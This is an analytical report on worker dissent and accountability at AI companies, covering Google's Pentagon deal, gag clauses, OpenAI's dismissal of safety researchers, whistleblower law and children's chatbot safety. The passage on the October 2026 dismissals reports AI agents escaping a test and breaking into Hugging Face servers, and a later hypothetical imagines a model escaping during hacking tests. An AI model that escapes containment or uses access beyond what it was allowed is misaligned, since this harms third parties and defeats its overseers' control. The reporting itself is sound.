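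Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 that night, because Google did not announce it internally. The anonymous DeepMind researcher independently told Fortune that many colleagues had not heard of the agreement or the letter. The researcher said the letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May. About four times as many people had signed the Maven petition, when Google was much smaller.

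Other reporting confirms several parts of Turner's story. The New York Times reported the petition to Dean, and Dean publicly supported Anthropic. The legal experts who spoke to Fortune agreed with Turner that Google's contract put no binding limits on the Pentagon. Only Turner's word supports his account of what managers told him, his lunch with Dean and the fate of his proposal. He declined to say what Dean told him at the lunch, so readers cannot judge how close Dean came to acting.

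### Resignations and the effort to form a union

Turner left on 9 June without another job. That month René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also announced that he was leaving over the Pentagon contracts. The headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, comes from his parting judgement. At the time Turner knew of nobody else who had resigned because of the deal.

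More people resigned in October, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She began to doubt her employer when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. The day after news of the Pentagon deal broke, she took time off, combining sick leave with holiday. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected their technology to benefit society (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She spoke out despite a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids current or former employees from criticising the company.

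The BBC spoke to several other workers who had recently left DeepMind or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* (2026) reported that some feared AI would help armies select targets faster than the people nominally in charge could check them. Any promise of "human oversight" has this weakness, because if software proposes a target every few seconds, the officer who has to approve each one may do so without really checking it.

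Dean left Google in August, but no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon agreement. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge but acknowledged having no evidence of why Dean left. Google planned to invest in Dean's new company, which makes it less likely that he left in protest.

Some DeepMind staff have also sought recognition for a union, and Liguori discussed with The Intercept how unions could help employees dissent. A union could let staff raise objections together without each having to write to the chief executive. But under Britain's statutory procedure, an employer only has to negotiate with a recognised union about pay, hours and holidays. Unless Google agreed to discuss more, its staff would still have no formal say over military contracts. The union effort has not visibly affected the Pentagon deal.

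### Google's case for signing

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. Publicly, it said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract the day after it was signed.

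Google's leaders had already argued in 2025 that companies should help democratic governments keep their lead in AI. A supporter could add that elected governments, checked by courts and legislatures, have a better claim than a technology company to decide how a country defends itself. The appeals court's worry about a model shutting down mid-operation also applies to a supplier's veto, because commanders cannot plan to use a tool that its manufacturer might withdraw over a disagreement about the mission.

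Turner replied that Google could support a democracy without accepting every demand its current government made. He said it could have offered the Pentagon a long list of permitted uses while prohibiting a few. Google could plausibly have proposed this, but the Pentagon seemed unlikely to accept it, since Anthropic had offered roughly the same arrangement and lost the contract. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and said Google should then have walked away.

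Fortune noted that refusing could expose Google to significant legal and business consequences, and Anthropic's experience had shown how large they might be. Turner had made a similar point in a memo warning colleagues that Google would probably give in. Google held many government contracts and was also fighting the government in antitrust cases, so officials could put pressure on it in several ways. One could use these facts to excuse Google's decision or to explain why promises were never going to survive this kind of pressure.

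Google could also argue that its refusal would not have kept AI out of classified systems, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. The usual reply is that each company can use the others as an excuse. Turner thought a refusal by Google, which is much larger than Anthropic, might have encouraged others to resist. Nobody can test that now, but it was more plausible in February, when Google and Anthropic might have refused together, than in late April.

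### What the objections did affect

Google did not change the contract in response to employee dissent, so this case counts as "no change" under the definitions used for the other cases. There are signs that the dissent had smaller effects.

The clearest effect of employee dissent was that the Pentagon became wary of Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had given up Project Maven after employee protests. A former official said that the researchers' brief supporting Anthropic had added to these concerns, and that some people in the administration worried Google might "bow out again". The officials' hesitation may be one reason Google signed two months after OpenAI.

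It is doubtful that the delay helped the employees. Earlier dissent may have made the government less willing to give Google any discretion, since a customer who fears that a supplier will withdraw under pressure from its staff has good reason to demand a contract that gives the supplier no veto. Nobody has reported that this was the Pentagon's reason, and it wanted similar freedom from every company.

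Google also pulled out of a contest for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner took this as evidence that Google's reviews could still stop some projects. The drone project probably differed from the Gemini agreement in that reviewers could see what it was for. Under the April contract, the Pentagon does not need to submit each new use to Google, so reviewers have no chance to reject it. Google can therefore refuse to build a particular weapon but still supply a general model that helps someone else build or aim one.

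#### OpenAI's renegotiation

OpenAI's critics achieved more, though only a partial change. Employees objected to its agreement, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. By late April, The Next Web was describing the deal as amended, with limits on domestic surveillance. Analysts still disagree about how much those limits achieve.

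OpenAI's deal differed from Google's in several ways. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's position, then announced its own deal on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, which made it look as if OpenAI was profiting from a competitor's principles. Customers could respond immediately by cancelling their subscriptions. Google signed two months later without an announcement, after other companies had made similar deals, and attracted much less attention. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping "people have moved on". Staff and customers objected to OpenAI's deal at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but Google faced a staff protest without a comparable boycott and conceded nothing.

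#### Microsoft's position

Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic and also accepted "any lawful purpose" terms for its own AI. These positions are compatible because any company that sells to the government benefits if officials cannot destroy a supplier's other business over a disagreement about terms, whether or not it would refuse those terms itself. Microsoft's example shows that a large company could publicly oppose the Pentagon's tactics in March 2026 and still win Pentagon business. Google could probably have taken the same step, as Turner had urged, with only modest consequences.

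### Whether a few people have more leverage than many

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave. His reasoning about the labour market is sensible, because a company can replace 100 research engineers more easily than the co-leader of its most important AI project. He thought that if several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer them large retention bonuses and the group would collapse once a few accepted, so he wanted to rely on a single person whose departure would be enough.

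The events of 2026 did not test this claim, because there is no evidence that Dean threatened to leave. Turner infers that he did not, because the contract would otherwise contain some binding limits. But this assumes that a threat would have worked, which is the claim in dispute. If Dean had privately threatened to leave and Google had signed anyway, outsiders would see the same contract, and Turner would be wrong about Dean's leverage. Dean's later departure is little evidence either, since he left more than three months after Google signed.

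There is some evidence that prominent people attract more attention. Several leading researchers signed the brief, and Pentagon officials noticed. But those officials were also still thinking about the Maven protest, which had depended on large numbers of mostly unknown employees. Recruiting prominent people and organizing many employees may work best together. Turner gathered 250 signatures so that Dean would know he had support, and Dean's name gave the brief much of its publicity.

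Relying on one person also has a drawback, as Turner's story shows. When Dean declined to lead the review body, the plan lost most of its chance of success, and Turner had no one else with similar influence.

### Whether a seat at the table achieved anything

Hassabis had tried to protect DeepMind's work with a formal structure that would not depend on anyone's goodwill, but Google refused to give the laboratory that independence. He later told his biographer that he had put his energy into "creating real trust" instead, and wanted to be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner argues that the Pentagon agreement proves that this approach failed. He asks when senior people who cared about AI ethics could secure a binding provision if they could not secure a single one in this contract.

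The agreement is strong evidence against seeking limits from inside the company, because Hassabis had made his most explicit promises about autonomous weapons. OpenAI apparently accepted at least one firmer limit after a public backlash, while Google's insiders, who had direct access to the negotiators, secured only the wording "should not".

If Turner means that their presence achieved nothing, he goes too far. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and he knew of one senior person who had worked hard to stop the deal. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest also suggests that people inside the company could still block a project. Outsiders can't measure this influence, because there is no public record of the bad terms someone kept out of a classified contract. The same secrecy means that employees have to take it on trust that having such people in senior positions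 helps. Turner therefore wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws, which would remain in place if the leader employees were relying on changed his mind or left. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive just over three months after Google signed the agreement.

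## Contracts that restrict criticism, and dismissals at OpenAI

Sofia Liguori resigned from Google over its military and Israeli contracts. When she criticised the company in October 2026, she broke an agreement never to speak ill of it. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been ready to lose her job for protesting, but that "being sued by Google is different". OpenAI had dropped similar agreements in 2024, within a week of a news report about them. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

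### What the clauses forbid

A non-disparagement clause bans criticism of a company, even if the criticism is true and already public. A duty of confidentiality bans revealing the company's secrets, whether or not they are embarrassing. A former engineer who tells a newspaper that her old managers cared more about deadlines than safety would break a non-disparagement clause without revealing any secret. If she instead published unreleased test results showing that a model is remarkably safe, she would breach her duty of confidentiality, even though the results reflect well on the company.

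AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential, such as how they protect their models from theft. They have a weaker case for banning criticism. A non-disparagement clause can make sense when a company pays someone to settle a dispute, because both sides may want the argument to end, and a mutual clause also protects the employee's reputation. That doesn't justify requiring the same promise from every new employee, who has no dispute to settle.

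A court might refuse to enforce a broad clause, but the person who signed it can't be sure without a lawsuit, which a large company can afford far more easily. Suppose a former researcher owns $2 million in company shares and thinks there is a 5% chance she would lose them if she gave an interview. Her expected loss is $100,000, before any legal fees, and she gains nothing personally from the interview, so she may well stay silent even though she expects to win in court.

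Some agreements also forbid signers to mention that the agreement exists, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is quiet because they have no complaints or because they signed one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which they could not disclose. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. For many employees, this equity was worth far more than their salary.

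Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million at risk.

Sam Altman apologised the day after the Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published details from leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave it wide power to cancel their stakes or stop them from selling. He may have signed without reading closely. The documents also showed staff warning departing colleagues that refusing to sign their exit agreements could affect their equity,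 so staff were using the provision as a threat even if nobody had carried it out.

OpenAI reversed its policy in six days. On 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from the non-disparagement clauses, except those that bound both sides. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

Publicity seems to have been the main reason for OpenAI's concession. Altman wrote that the company had already been revising its exit papers for about a month, so objections from departing staff may have started the work. But new papers would have helped only people who had not yet left. The day after Vox published the documents, OpenAI issued a general release for those who had already signed. The company also had a commercial reason to act quickly, because engineers it wanted to hire would hesitate to accept equity that it could cancel.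 OpenAI gave up very little by making the concession, since it did not have to delay a product or lose a customer.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks from activities that were still legal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

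The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

| Request | What companies have done since |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism about risks, or take away earned pay because of it | OpenAI had dropped its ban days earlier. Anthropic promised in October 2024 that its contracts would not stop people from raising safety concerns. Google made a partial change in 2026 |
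| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Several companies have anonymous internal channels, and California now requires them of the largest developers. No company is known to offer one that reaches all three |
| Let staff raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets | No large company is known to have accepted this in full |
| Do not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No large company is known to have accepted this |

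The companies have moved furthest on the first request, which causes them some embarrassment but keeps their secrets protected. The fourth is much harder to accept because a company would have to let employees publish its confidential information if they decided its procedures had failed. An employee could be wrong about the danger or the procedures, and competitors could read whatever the employee published. The signatories tried to limit this problem by asking first for a trustworthy anonymous route, so that few people would need to go public. Companies have not built one that meets the letter's standard, so employees have good reason to want the fourth request granted too.

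### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

Two of the letter's signatories had worked at Google DeepMind, but the laboratory's ban on criticism attracted little attention until The Washington Post reported on it on 3 November 2026. The story described employees in London who thought they had important information about AI but could not share it. Many had signed the clause as a condition of being hired. The story reached readers in several countries through summaries such as *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*, on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал.

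Dozens of Google employees had discussed the clause in an internal group, where some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One told the Post that the public had a right to know about the technology and often learned of its harms only when staff spoke out. Another believed Google mainly wanted to intimidate its workforce. It was unclear whether Google could legally enforce the clause, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026).

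Google said it did not apply the ban to former employees and had already changed its contracts for new staff. The researchers wanted it to change existing contracts too. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google "will ease" the terms, so the timing of the change is uncertain. Google has not published the old or new wording.

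That week a Google executive also told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Breese's article credits Liguori's resignation with causing a "U-turn". She probably contributed, since she had shown that a former employee would openly break the clause, and suing a new mother over her objections to military AI would have looked bad. But the Post's report and her former colleagues' complaints came at almost the same time. If Google had never applied the clause to leavers, as its statement suggests, the executive was announcing an existing practice that Liguori had not known about when she spoke out.

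| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On joining, in many cases |
| What they feared | Losing equity they had earned | A lawsuit |
| Change for the future | OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers | Google changed contracts for new staff |
| Change for people who had already signed | OpenAI released them in writing, unless the clause was mutual | Google said it would not enforce the clause once they left |

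Google's response was a partial change. A former employee can now point to the executive's statement, and a court might hold Google to it, but she would have to go to court to find out. A later executive could take a different view. Rewriting the old contracts would remove much of this doubt, and if Google does not intend to use the clause against former employees, it would lose almost nothing by releasing them from it. The reported assurance covers only people who have left, so an engineer who criticises DeepMind publicly while working there could presumably still face discipline.

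### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI gave its reason on 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. It said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter, OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers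 in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were.

The researchers each described a different reason for their firing. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluator METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

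Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

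Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

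All three deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and they say the article harmed their work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared memo meant for the board, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI was later reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because anyone who cares about security might use disappearing messages, not only someone leaking secrets. But the setting might have made it difficult for OpenAI to establish what the researchers had shared.

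#### What is not public

OpenAI has not published its investigation or said which information the researchers mishandled or which rules they broke. The missing rules matter because the letter describes policies that OpenAI was still developing during an unprecedented investigation. If the rules were unclear, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still done something his managers considered a serious breach. Privacy may limit what OpenAI can disclose about former employees, but all three have discussed their own cases publicly, and OpenAI can describe its rules without discussing individuals.

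NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the researchers called OpenAI's reasons for firing them pretexts, and that OpenAI repeatedly denied this. The public evidence can't settle the dispute, and the differences between the explanations can support either side. The accusation against Wang was about email, which doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI simply wanted to punish contact with outside safety groups. But a company looking for excuses to remove three outspoken people might well find a different one for each.

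Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, OpenAI ignored an internal warning about roughly the kind of failure that followed.

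The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to outsiders, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to stop all such contact. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations, which would help even if the company was right to fire them. They also asked it to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

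OpenAI's 2024 reversal may have made it easier for the three to criticise the company in public, which they did about a week after losing their jobs. The old exit papers barred such criticism by anyone who had signed them to protect their equity.

Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dismissal that raises the same difficulty. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, because the employer holds most of the evidence.

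### What the law protects

Contracts and company policies matter less where the law gives employees a right to report. No single US federal law protects whistleblowers in general, and the protections for private-sector staff mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. In July 2024, for example, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could discourage staff from contacting regulators. They could rely on securities law, which forbids companies to obstruct such reports. Usually no similar law protects an employee who warns that a model is dangerous.

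#### California

SB 53 protects staff who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic" risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company cannot use a contract to prevent these reports.

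The late amendments that Winshell criticised limited the law to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Shane Jones, who tested Microsoft's image generator in his spare time, would probably not have qualified. Korbak's role might have qualified him, but the law does not mention reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

#### The United Kingdom and the European Union

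UK law, which applies to most of DeepMind's London staff, is broader in that the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. The Act also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report, including DeepMind's clause.

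But the Act protects people who disclose information, and sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator. If a former researcher tells a journalist only that Google has lost its principles, whistleblower law will probably not protect her, so the non-disparagement clause matters most for this kind of criticism.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and nobody can sign the protection away. To qualify, a person needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it. They can go public if official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

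#### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and added contractors. Both versions were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to pass and strengthen them. One of them, Koch, founded the whistleblower group AIWI, so their article is partly advocacy. But they point out, persuasively, that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" test for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

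#### A serious risk that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer whose job includes assessing risks is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. She estimates that each test has a 1 in 50 chance of the model escaping and disrupting a hospital's computers, which would injure about ten patients. Her managers plan 20 more tests, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. They refuse to add safeguards because this would delay the release, and no law requires them to. She wants to warn the government.

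| Where she works | Could she report it safely? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | Ten injuries fall far below the catastrophic threshold |
| New York | Probably | Unlike most states, New York protects reports of serious public danger without a legal violation |
| Anywhere in the US, under the proposed act | Probably | The danger is specific and substantial, and it need not be illegal |
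| United Kingdom | Perhaps | Danger to health counts, but she must show it is "likely" |
| European Union | Perhaps | She needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law |

The answer for California would change if her company had promised in its published safety framework to monitor every test and was not doing so. The company would then be violating SB 53, and she could report the violation. Employees therefore have a stake in how precisely a company writes its framework.

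In the UK, tribunals have sometimes read "likely" to mean more probable than not, and a 33% chance falls short. With 35 tests, the chance would pass 50%. She could also argue that patients are endangered as soon as they face a real risk, even if they will probably be unharmed. Choosing a regulator would be another practical problem, because the UK has none responsible for AI models in general.

Conduct that is lawful elsewhere may breach the risk rules in the EU's AI Act, but the Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If an employee reported a concern about such testing, her protection could depend on whether she reasonably believed that the Act applied.

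Even a strong law mostly helps an employee after her company has already fired her for reporting a concern. She could bring a claim and might win compensation or her job back, but she would first have to show that she was fired because of her report. A company with a separate complaint about her conduct could dispute that for years.

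## Children and AI: Meta's chatbot rules and Google Search in schools

Until August 2025, Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The company deleted that permission after Reuters obtained the rules and asked about them. In November 2026, Google announced that schools could give students Google Search only if the schools accepted its built-in AI features. Outsiders led the opposition in both disputes. Journalists and politicians pressed Meta, while parents, teachers and school districts objected to Google's plan. Some employees also objected, but those at Meta did so privately, and those at Google joined a protest that others had started.

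### The rules Meta had approved

Meta offers a chatbot called Meta AI inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. The people who built and trained them worked from an internal document of more than 200 pages on which answers were acceptable. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that the document allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and describe a child as attractive. It did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

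Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. After Reuters sent its questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

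### Why several departments said yes

Google's reviewers had tried to block Bard, and a manager removed their recommendation. At Meta, the departments that might have stopped the rule approved it, so giving reviewers more power would not have helped unless they had also judged the rule differently.

One possible explanation is that nobody senior read the passages closely. A lawyer who receives 200 pages of sample prompts and answers may check the parts about defamation and assume that a child safety specialist has checked the rest. If each department relies on the others in this way, they can all approve a bad rule that none of them has properly considered. Meta called the passages errors, which fits this explanation.

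The reviewers may also have read the passages and accepted them. According to the document, an acceptable answer was not necessarily an ideal one, so the reviewers were deciding what to tolerate. Asking someone to mark exactly where a romantic conversation with a child becomes unacceptable implies that some such conversations are fine. It would have been better to ask whether a chatbot should have them at all.

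Internal messages suggest that Meta's safety staff asked for stricter limits on the chatbots and were overruled. New Mexico's attorney general had filed the messages in a lawsuit against the company, and Reuters described them in January 2026. In early 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy had argued against letting adults create romantic AI characters presented as under 18, and its global head of safety had agreed. Other staff wrote that they had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, attributing the decision to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta said the state had picked documents that gave a misleading picture. The messages don't show that anyone objected to the passages Reuters published.

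In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived but restricted what accounts registered to minors could do. It still did not correct the document, which permitted romantic conversations for another four months, until a reporter had a copy.

### What legislators, regulators and courts did

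Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report and asked Meta for drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use.

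In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The order did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to take steps to keep them from producing sexually explicit material for minors. The Reuters report may have helped the bill pass, but a state senator had introduced it months before the report came out. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal then proposed a federal ban on AI companions for minors.

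Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which was close to what its staff had reportedly requested in 2024. In January 2026, when New Mexico's case against it was about to go to trial, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. In March a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The case was mainly about the dangers children faced on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict was not a judgement on the chatbot rules.

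Meta reversed itself when it deleted the romantic passages, and the cause is unusually clear because the company said it was responding to a reporter's questions. Microsoft had reacted similarly in 2024, when it blocked some image prompts within two days of a news report. The cause of Meta's later limits on teenagers' use is harder to identify, because by then the company faced senators, attorneys general, the FTC and a trial. Its safety staff may also have used the scandal to win arguments they had lost before.

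### What Google announced for schools

Google's dispute began in August 2026, when the company switched on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, its platform for assignments and class materials. Until then, schools could turn Gemini on only for students aged 18 or over, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press story, *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject*. Parents, educators and child development experts protested. New York City and Los Angeles, which have the country's largest school districts, banned generative AI tools in elementary and middle schools while they worked out their policies.

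Some educators were less concerned. One told Education Week that nearly all his students could already use Gemini on their phones, so what mattered was "who is learning to use AI" (*Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12*, 2026).

On 3 November Google changed its approach. Students in primary and secondary schools would have no access to Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom or Google Search unless their school's administrators "explicitly turn them on", according to the announcement quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). The new controls are due in early 2027.

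This gave the August critics much of what they wanted on Gemini. Google dropped the default they had objected to and said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. But the announcement created a new dispute, because Search now includes its own generative AI. AI Overviews are summaries that appear with the results, and AI Mode lets a user ask questions in a conversation. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) describes how a student who searches for "mitochondria" first sees an AI summary of what mitochondria do, with a diagram.

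Schools can choose between two forms of Search, both of which use generative AI, according to a Yahoo Tech article quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026). One resembles the public version, with AI Overviews and AI chat. The other is a Guided Learning mode, powered by Gemini, that takes students through a problem step by step instead of simply giving them the answer.

| What a school turns on | What its students get |
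|---|---|
| Nothing | No Gemini products and no Google Search |
| Gemini products only | The chatbot and related tools, without Search |
| Search only | Search with its AI features, without the separate Gemini products |
| Gemini products and Search | All of them |

Many critics want Search without AI-generated answers, but Google does not offer it. The rule covers school-managed accounts, so it doesn't affect students' own accounts at home.

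### Google's reasons and its clarification

Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that if a school refused AI altogether, its students would see a message that Search was unavailable. Google also said it had surveyed administrators and teachers and believed schools should control AI in their classrooms, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*.

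Many people first thought the policy required schools to accept Gemini in order to keep Search. An early version of the Associated Press story, published by ABC News (2026), reported that schools opting out of Google's AI tools would lose Search. Later that day Google clarified that administrators could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately, and a later version of the story reflected this.

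Google told Ars Technica that it had not changed its policy, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), though some coverage described the clarification as a retreat. The announcement supports Google's account, since nothing in its wording required schools to turn the products on together. The clarification corrected a damaging misunderstanding, but it did not address the objections of districts that opposed AI answers inside Search.

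Google's argument from control works for Gemini, which schools can now refuse without giving up anything else, but not as well for Search, where a school that wants less AI has to give up the whole product. The argument from integration is more plausible, because Google would have to maintain a separate version of Search for schools. But the way Google has built Search doesn't show that a version without AI summaries is impossible. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has used another company's app to block AI Overviews since September. If an outside company can hide them, Google presumably can too, although AI may still affect other parts of the results.

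Google could also argue that Guided Learning addresses teachers' worries better than removing AI would. A student stuck on an equation might learn more from a series of hints than from ten links, one of which leads to a full solution. This depends on how well the mode works with students, and schools had little chance to find out before Google asked them to choose.

### How schools and officials reacted

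Google has unusual power over schools. It is by far the largest supplier of education technology in the United States and says that 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide. Districts that had bought Chromebooks, Google's low-cost laptops, and organised their lessons in Classroom now had to renegotiate part of an arrangement they had taken for granted. New York and Los Angeles had both restricted generative AI while relying on Google Search for research, and the policy would prevent them from doing both.

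Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, accused Google of "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also criticised the company. The president of New York's state teachers' union said Google could not "hold school districts hostage", and Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, used almost the same words ten days later. Gonez thought the timing was deliberate, since the announcement came soon after the two largest districts had restricted AI. Google may instead have been responding to the anger over Gemini, which was also growing then. On 9 November Senator Ed Markey wrote to Sundar Pichai about the policy.

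Parents in Chicago were protesting by then, according to *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026). Later that month, *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reported that parents and educators had demonstrated outside Google offices in six cities. The demonstrators, like Google's own staff, asked for access to Search without AI.

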